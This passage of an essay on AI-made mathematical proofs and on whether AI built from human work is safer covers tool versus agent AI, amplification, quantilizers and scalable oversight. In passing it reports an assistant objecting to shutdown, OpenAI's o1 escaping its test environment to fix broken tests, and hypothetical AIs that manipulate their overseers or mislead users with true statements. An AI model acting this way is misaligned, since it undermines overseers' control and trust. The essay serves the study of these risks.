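On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

A unique game consists of a graph and a set of colours, with a rule for each edge. Once one end of an edge has a colour, the rule allows exactly one colour at the other end. For example, a graph might have three dots, A, B and C, each joined to the other two, with colours numbered 0, 1 and 2, going back to 0 after 2. If B must be one more than A, C one more than B, and A one more than C, then giving A colour 0, B colour 1 and C colour 2 satisfies all three rules. If the last rule is instead that A must equal C, no colouring can satisfy more than two.

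It is easy to check whether all the rules in a game can hold together, by trying each colour for one dot and working out which colours the others must then have. This method fails if even a few rules have to be broken. Khot conjectured that, given enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1 per cent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The conjecture covers any such pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0.

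Proofs in this field usually encode each colour as a long string of bits, so that a checker can catch most inconsistencies by reading only a few bits. The standard encoding, called the long code, records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the colour. There are eight such questions for three colours and more than a million for 20. Much of the skill lies in finding a suitable encoding.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes some of the messages that Moshkovitz, Aaronson's spouse, sent on the evening of the release. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" through a recursive construction, rather than using the long code or a known shorter alternative. Moshkovitz also found the paper horribly written, with often irrelevant citations, and needed another AI model's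 help to read it.

If this judgement holds up, the proof goes beyond the unit distance result, where at least the tools were familiar to specialists. But the judgement was made before anyone had really understood the proof, and careful reading sometimes turns up earlier sources, as when Bloom traced ideas in the cycle double cover proof to a 1983 paper. The proof comes with a Lean version, which establishes that it is correct but can't establish that its ideas are new. Moshkovitz suspects that a more natural proof may exist, using a different code, and people were also making progress of their own. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result while rumours of the AI proof were circulating. Still, an unfamiliar construction is hard to explain as borrowing when no earlier source is known.

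Some of the other results suggest the same conclusion. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it could consult a suitable list of yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's model showed that it could, though most specialists had expected the opposite. The model also found a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, using an approach that Aaronson describes as completely different from the one people had been refining.

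### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. If each whole number *x* above 1 had a probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) presents the hypothesis to general readers as the claim that the error up to *n* never gets much larger than √*n*, which is 1,000 in this case.

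On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge traces it to an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial with a repeated root at each point to be counted. If a polynomial of degree 100 has a fivefold root at every such point, there can be at most 20 such points, because a polynomial can't have more roots than its degree, even counting repeats. A root is fivefold if the polynomial and its first four derivatives are all zero there. This method is hard to carry over to primes because one can't differentiate a whole number.

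Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on who did what. Alpöge had seen how to combine two different ideas in a simplified setting, and guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then "began to leave me in awe". One of Claude's suggestions was to replace repeated roots with a chain of theta lifts (operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another). For a sum over numbers up to *X*, the chain would have √*X* links, or 1,000 for numbers up to a million. Alpöge says there were tens of equally striking contributions.

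This account comes from one participant, Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. Still, he gives away credit that a mathematician would normally want to keep. If his account is roughly right, the proof rests on Stepanov's method, Alpöge's choice of direction and Claude's way of making the method work for primes. The competence was then joint, like the points in the substitution test that appear only when both parts of a system are good.

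Some of the material came from another company's AI mathematics, whereas the borrowed-intelligence argument assumes that contributors are people. Alpöge's timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the full proof on 16 November. There will be more such cases as AI results enter the literature. Tracing the chain back until it reaches people would prove too much, as it did with the surgeon and her teachers.

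The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a full check of its 175,187 files found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. More than 99 per cent of the original had been unnecessary, so its length is a poor measure of how much thought went into it.

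Nobody yet knows how new the mathematics is. In a March interview quoted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Terence Tao of UCLA was fairly sure that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the proof must have added something. But Williams reports that it is too long and too rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will help elsewhere, and Rubinstein is still working on a readable guide. The second draft was 265 pages long and left thirteen intermediate claims to be proved in ordinary mathematical terms.

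*Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a number theorist's blog, borrows Litt's comparison of Alpöge to someone who found a book containing a proof in Borges's Library of Babel and took it off the shelf. In a footnote, Persiflage partly withdraws the comparison because it makes Alpöge sound too passive. A better reason for caution is that finding a particular book in that library takes as much selection as writing it.

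The post's stronger point is that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, and now one can exist without that understanding. For Persiflage, that means the work on the Riemann hypothesis can begin. Aaronson similarly expects that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. This is a good reason not to treat a proof as the whole of mathematics, but it gives little support to calling the proof borrowed, since no person had understood it beforehand either.

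Three days later, two companies reached the same theorem on the same day. For a 2 by 2 table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables work similarly, with many more terms. There are shortcuts for calculating large determinants, and since the late 1970s mathematicians had conjectured that there are none of comparable power for permanents. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's showed that the work needed for an *n* by *n* table grows at least as fast as

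$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant *c*, while OpenAI's gave the same formula with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The different bounds suggest that neither proof was a copy of the other. Two systems can of course draw on the same literature, including the results that OpenAI had released in October. But it is harder to put a success down to one mathematician's guidance, or to one lucky run, when two companies have it on the same day.

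### Research without a checker

All these successes come from the field that Davies treated as an exception because a program can check whether the work is right. The research group Epoch AI tested models on more typical work by giving them tasks from its own staff's jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project. Models had to gather the background information and use the right tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026 the leading models scored 65 per cent on average.

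A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

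The tasks come from a single organisation, and its staff decided what counted as good. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and a gain of 17 points in a month would be fast if it reflects a general improvement. But the weaknesses Hong describes are close to what the cultural-technology view would predict, and they appeared in the same month as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

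The earlier calculation about choosing the best of many drafts suggests why both can be true, since the benefit of extra drafts depended on *r*, the selector's accuracy. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject every faulty attempt, so a system can try many unusual ideas and keep the one that works. A model writing a research plan has to judge its own ideas. If it prefers them to better ones, its *r* is low, and producing a thousand plans would help very little. Such a model is better off staying close to ideas that people have already found good.

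Checkers also don't choose problems. Erdős, Khot and Riemann posed the questions that these models answered, and mathematicians had spent decades establishing that the answers mattered. Epoch's tasks come closer to testing the ability to judge what matters, because whoever does the work has to decide which finding deserves attention. On present evidence, models can add a great deal once someone has defined success, but they depend much more on human judgement when nobody has.

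## Whether borrowed intelligence makes a system safer

An AI system whose competence comes entirely from people can seem reassuring. One might expect it to have roughly the same goals as people, stop roughly where they stop, and need them to keep it going. A system that adds competence of its own seems to offer none of these assurances.

The inference that borrowed intelligence makes a system safer contains three separate claims. The first is that a system built from human work will respect what people care about. The second is that it can't go far beyond what people can do, or improve much faster than they do. The third is that people decide what happens to its output. AlphaGo Zero shows that people can control a system that isn't bound by human limits. It learned without human games and soon played better than anyone, but people still controlled it completely because all it could do was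 choose where to put stones on a board.

The simplest form of the claim about values is hard to defend, since people write about cruelty and deceit as well as kindness. If Grosse and colleagues' tracing is right, the AI assistant that objected to being shut down borrowed its objection from human stories, which made it no safer. A more careful version covers only systems that imitate trusted people acting much as they normally would. Two proposals for safer AI, Paul Christiano's amplification and Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, are attempts to build on this narrower version.

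### Better tools and an unchanged brain

The claim about limits came up in November 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools would help improve one another. The company would keep the improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries.

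Douglas Engelbart, who hoped that better tools would help people build still better ones, came closest to trying this. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson thought that useful tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large community. He asked why a small group of AI minds should succeed with a plan that had failed for Engelbart.

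Yudkowsky answered that every cycle of Engelbart's process went through a human brain, which Engelbart could not redesign with a computer mouse. Cutting and pasting text saves a writer effort, but most of the work is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated the share of effort spent struggling with the typewriter by a factor of ten, a gain he expected to be 20 per cent would be 2 per cent.

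Yudkowsky used *k* for how much further improvement each improvement brings. In a simple version, a gain of size *g* leads to another of size *kg*, then one of *k*²*g*, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

$$g + kg + k^2g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-k}$$

With *k* = 0.1, an initial gain of 50 per cent grows to about 56 per cent and stops. With *k* = 0.9 it grows to 500 per cent, and with *k* at 1 or above it grows without limit. Yudkowsky put Engelbart's *k* far below 1. Engelbart's team also relied on progress made elsewhere. A group that produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses, and becomes 50 per cent more productive, speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 per cent. The result would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised its user's IQ by a point.

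Hanson doubted Yudkowsky's suggestion that computers had made office workers only 10 per cent more productive. He also asked why only changes to the mind itself should count as recursive, when many inventions widen the range of things people can change. Yudkowsky replied that only gains that feed into further gains matter here. Those are the right gains to measure, but neither of them had measured them. Yudkowsky's own example of Eurisko, a program that could rewrite its rules for finding better rules, shows that self-modification isn't enough to keep a system improving. Eurisko ran out of improvements even with help from its author, Douglas Lenat.

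If Yudkowsky is right about Engelbart, progress was limited because every cycle of improvement depended on the human brain, wherever the tools' competence came from. AlphaGo Zero's training had no such limit, since its network and its search improved each other. A language model trained entirely on human writing could enter a similar loop if it could do the research that improves language models. People would then no longer set the pace, even though all the model's competence might be borrowed. A program that reasons in a thoroughly inhuman way, on the other hand, will improve slowly if every change has to wait for an engineer. So the claim about limits depends on the work people still do, and borrowing doesn't guarantee that they will go on doing it.

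### An AI that only gives directions

Another way to keep people in the process is to have the AI give advice and let only people act on it. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Singularity Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. In his description, such a tool first calculates which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data, and then summarises the result for the user. An agent has the same first step but then carries out the action. Since programmers can usually separate the steps, Karnofsky expected that even a vastly intelligent AI could run as a tool. It would have no goal that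 it could advance by misleading the user. If it needed more data, it could report this and let people decide whether to collect it.

In this proposal, safety comes from human control over what happens after the tool finds a plan. The proposal doesn't require borrowed intelligence, because the tool could be far better than any person at finding plans.

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) argues that "show the user a plan" sounds safe mainly because it is stated in English. A program needs a criterion for choosing among possible explanations. Suppose it looks for a cheap way to get rid of someone's disease and must describe the outcome accurately. A reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out that it could tell the patient that death was certain and close, and the patient might commit suicide in despair. The prediction would have been accurate, and the disease would be gone at no cost.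 If the only criterion is a good outcome, the program may do best by giving a false explanation that leads the user to that outcome.

The objection is strong against a program that chooses its words by predicting how people will react to them. It is much weaker against Google Maps, which draws every route in the same format regardless of how the driver will feel about it. Chatbots fall in between. Developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, so the training favours wording that people like, whether or not anyone wrote a goal into the program.

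Even fixed, honest advice can have effects that nobody chose. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen points out that route planners change the traffic they describe, and mentions Braess's paradox. In a standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from a town to a factory by a northern or a southern road. Each road has a narrow stretch, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow stretch comes first on the northern road and last on the southern road. When 2,000 drivers take each road, every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

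Now an app shows all 4,000 drivers a side street that connects the end of the northern narrow stretch to the start of the southern one and takes almost no time to drive. They all use both narrow stretches, so the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching routes alone, because a route with either wide stretch would take 85 minutes. Every driver received correct advice and chose freely, but the trip now takes everyone 15 minutes longer than before.

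Gwern mainly argues that people won't stick with tools. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, making the program infinitely fast only doubles the overall speed, so there is strong pressure to remove the person. The person may also stop being useful. In advanced chess, where people and programs play as teams, people at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Gwern writes, wins increasingly came from human mistakes on the opposing team, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

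Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and what experiment to run will learn more from the same effort than one that takes whatever it receives. And since an agent can always decline to act, it should in principle do at least as well as a tool. That last point assumes the agent has learned when not to act, which people worried about safety doubt. It is also only about performance, so it can't show that using an agent is wise.

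The economic prediction has held up well. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks, and a team of agents proved the cycle double cover conjecture. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that training for effectiveness tends to make models behave more like agents whether or not developers want this. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

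A newer defence of advisory AI relies on what its training rewards. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that training an AI component only to predict is very unlikely to produce a dangerous one. The argument covers harms that need many coordinated errors. If a harm required 20 particular wrong answers, and each occurred independently by chance 1 per cent of the time, all 20 would occur together once in 10⁴⁰ cases. Dangerous predictors should therefore be a tiny share of all those that are about equally accurate. The training must also not favour that tiny share, which rules out reinforcement learning that makes the system prefer some future states of the world to others. Because this condition applies to training methods, a predictor could meet it and still have far more knowledge than any person. Most agents now sold by companies would probably fail it, since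 developers train them to bring about results.

### A person with many copies

Christiano's amplification is meant to make a system more capable while preserving the human judgement it starts from. A person has a day to answer a hard question and can pass smaller questions to copies of themselves, who can pass still smaller ones to further copies. If everyone passes on ten questions and this continues for five levels, 111,111 people each contribute a day's work.

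Nobody can hire 111,111 copies of one person, so AI models would stand in for them. Write *H* for the person and *A*ₙ for the current model. The next model is

$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distil}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

Amplifying means letting the person answer questions with many copies of the current model as assistants. Distilling means training a new model to give the same answers quickly and without help. The person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero's training followed a similar cycle, with search as the amplifying step.

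In an exchange with Christiano in 2018, Yudkowsky objected that a system made up of decent people may not itself be decent. He compared this to John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules and produces fluent Chinese replies. The person in the room may have strong tastes in food but can't express them in a restaurant order, because they don't know they are writing one. Likewise, the nine-year-old who helped Herbert Simon's family act out a theorem-proving program would have had no way to object if the cards had been part of a harmful calculation.

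Yudkowsky asked how people who each learn a little algebra in a day could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they did it by following a procedure that none of them understood, they could not use their good intentions to guide it. Worse, if the procedure worked by seeking their approval, a system much cleverer than the people in it might learn to manipulate them.

Christiano replied that systems go wrong because something in them is searching hard for the wrong thing. He planned to start with weak models that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding such a search, and repeat. He said this didn't rely on good parts adding up to a good whole. He agreed that even well-meaning members could carry out a harmful search, and that amplification would then have failed. He thought the real disagreement was over how far people can break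 hard thinking into small pieces, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

They also compared amplification with AlphaGo, whose training had an outside check at every stage because the rules of Go determine who won. Amplification relies only on the judgement of the people in it, so Yudkowsky thought it could work only if those people would reach good answers given unlimited time. Christiano accepted this and thought they would.

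Yudkowsky and Christiano both saw that exact imitation would help a great deal, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. But Yudkowsky argued that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A Go program could beat a historical master long before it could imitate his play well enough to fool scholars. An AI able to imitate a whole person convincingly might therefore already be dangerous. Christiano agreed that one couldn't count on perfect copies. He wanted a more capable overseer to examine each model's reasoning as well as its answers, and he wanted methods for making models reliable in the worst cases. If either proved impossible, he said, he would be largely convinced that the approach was doomed.

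Yudkowsky's objection shows that the values of the parts are not enough to establish the values of the whole. Any claim about a large assembly's values therefore has to be based on how the assembly works, even if everyone in it is a copy of one kind person. Christiano never claimed that the parts' values were enough, and the objection doesn't show that such an assembly would do harm.

### When a feed picks the angriest posts

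A social media feed can go wrong even if its program has no model of people, does no inhuman reasoning and writes no new text. Humans write all the posts, and the program only chooses which ones to show. Suppose a site has 10,000 new posts, of which 200 are hostile. Each post has an engagement score, which predicts how likely people are to click, reply or keep reading. The scores for each kind of post follow a bell curve with the same spread, but hostile posts score 1.5 standard deviations higher on average. If the feed shows the 100 posts with the highest scores, about 33 of them will be hostile, so selection alone raises the hostile share from 2% to about 33%.

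Someone who reads this feed will probably overestimate how hostile other people are, though none of the people who posted meant to give that impression. An angry post about a rail strike may have expressed only anger about the strike, and most of the site's users wrote nothing angry.

Real feeds have shown the same tendency. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose with the newest posts from the accounts each user followed. The ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the ranking picked for them.

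An experiment on the social network Bluesky gives stronger evidence that the selection rule is responsible. Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so the researchers didn't need a company's cooperation. According to Northwestern (2026), they recruited 2,000 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one showed the newest first, and one reduced the weight of extreme users to better represent the overall conversation. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that the engagement feed amplified toxic and emotional posts and made users think politics was more polarised. The feed that reduced the weight of extreme users showed less divisive material, and people enjoyed the site more.

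This substitution test changed only the rule for selecting posts, and all three feeds drew on posts from the same network. The effects on users differed with the rule, which is direct evidence against inferring that a system is safer because its intelligence is borrowed.

An engagement feed reflects what people choose to read, which may not be what they value. People can spend an evening reading an argument that they wish they had never opened. A study of X described by Stanford (2026) found that the feed's choices didn't match the values users said they held. The better the algorithm became at interpreting behaviour, the further its choices drifted from what users cared about. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) adds that Democrats saw more of the posts designed to make people angry, for reasons that remain unclear. What people say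 they value isn't always a better guide than what they do, but a system that borrows from people's clicks is still using a poor stand-in for their values.

### Quantilizers and the price of selection

If hard selection can turn harmless material into a harmful result, one remedy is to select less hard. Jessica Taylor (2016) developed this remedy in *Quantilizers*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her proposal is the most exact version of the claim that a system is safer when it stays close to human behaviour.

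A quantilizer starts from a distribution *D* of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by how well they serve a stated goal, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. With *q* = 1, it imitates the person. As *q* approaches zero, its choice approaches the action that scores best among those the person might take.

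Keeping a fraction *q* can make an action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. So if *c*(*a*) is the harm that action *a* does, and *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q} \times \text{(expected harm from the person)}$$

If the person would cause a disaster once in 10,000 times and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100 times. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous action is among the best-scoring 1 per cent. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

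The next table shows the gain in quality that comes with the risk, assuming that the quality of the person's actions follows a bell curve and that the goal measures it perfectly except in the rare disasters. Quality is in standard deviations above the person's average.

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Average quality | Highest possible rate of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000 |
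| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | No protection |

Each step multiplies the possible harm by ten and adds less quality than the one before. Choosing the best of *n* drafts has a similar limit, since no draft can become more than *n* times as likely. This is also why the feed in the earlier example was unprotected. It kept the top 1 per cent of posts, so hostile posts could become up to 100 times as common. Since one post in 50 was already hostile, that limit didn't rule out a feed made up entirely of hostile posts.

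MIRI gives the example of an AI asked to reduce cancer rates. It could do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. A program that looks for the highest score might choose this, but a person almost never would, so a quantilizer almost never would either. In the online discussion *Explained Simply*, a commenter restates a theorem by Taylor that if all you know about the possible harm is that a trusted way of acting keeps it low on average, no other method gets a higher score than a quantilizer with the same worst-case guarantee.

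The commenter also notes a resemblance to the penalty in ordinary language-model training. Under the reward formula given earlier, with a reward between 0 and 1 and a penalty strength of 0.25, no answer can become more than *e*⁴ (about 55) times as likely as it was before training. But the guarantee is only as good as the starting point, and a model trained on the whole internet is a less safe starting point than a trusted person.

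The guarantee also holds only if harm is never scored below zero, so that benefits from some actions can't offset harm from others. Suppose half of a person's actions have unstated effects worth 100 points and the other half have unstated effects worth −100, so that on average the person does no net harm. If the stated goal favours the second half, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 loses 100 points every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that without an upper limit on such hidden benefits, quantilizers have no guarantee, while plain imitation keeps one.

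Repeated selection can also weaken the protection. If a disaster takes two steps, and a person would take both once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer that selects from the best 1 per cent of actions at each step can make the disaster 100 × 100 times as likely, and therefore certain. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in a single task. Selecting once among whole plans avoids this multiplication, but requires a distribution of whole plans that people might make.

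Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games, each with a stated score that differed from what the designer wanted. In the pinball game, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and nudge the table to collect points forever. Programs trained to maximise the stated score achieved high scores but performed badly by the designer's real standard. The quantilizers, which imitated the better-scoring human runs, beat these programs in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation of all the human runs in only one game, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including the pinball game, where the theory offered a guarantee. In these small tests, most of the improvement over the maximising programs therefore came from imitating people, and little came from selecting the better-scoring runs.

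*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its rate of harm. It also warns that stronger selection seems to improve performance right up to the point of failure. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The basic trade-off would remain even without these practical obstacles. A quantilizer is safe because it stays close to what people do, and it can add competence only by giving up some of that safety.

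### Judging work that nobody could have done

Karnofsky's tool, Christiano's assembly and any system trained on ratings all need someone who can tell good output from bad. Judging output is often easier than producing it, since anyone can check a completed sudoku. But *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* gives two cases where judging is hard. If someone asks the chess program Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to work out for themselves whether the protein would fold as the AI predicts.

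Sometimes a program can do the checking. Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was too long for anyone to read. But a checker tests only the property someone gave it. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI for a program that solves Rubik's cubes. It is easy to test that the program solves them, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out radio signals. This difficulty matters a great deal for software, drugs or economic plans, but little for a proof, which only has to be a correct proof of the right statement.

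Another approach is to give the human judge an AI assistant. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question about a story. The models could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and the passages the models quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent with no help. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, even though one debater was always arguing for a falsehood. This is encouraging because it suggests that the truth was easier to argue for well.

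However, those judges were handicapped by not having read the story, which a quotation can make up for, and it is less clear what would help a judge who can't follow an argument. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when both had the same information and the debaters were more capable. The second case is closer to that of a person reviewing a plan they could never have made.

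AI assistants can also look for specific faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise computer code. For naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to those written by paid humans 63 per cent of the time. The model also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

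False alarms can matter as much as missed faults. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are dangerous, and that an AI critic flags 90 of these and a fifth of the harmless ones. The reviewer gets 2,070 warnings, and only one in 23 is real. Someone who has dismissed 20 warnings in a row is likely to dismiss the next one too. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same of people who approve AI agents' actions all day.

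All three experiments date from 2024. Both the critics and the systems they would have to check have become far more capable since then, so the scores are weak evidence about present models. People do already depend on assistants, though. Dana Moshkovitz needed one to read the Unique Games proof. Such an assistant may miss the same errors as the first model if developers trained both on similar material. Lean could confirm that the proof's result was correct whatever the assistant missed. But someone reviewing an AI's plan for a new drug or a city's power grid would have little besides the assistant's explanation to check it against until people tried the plan.
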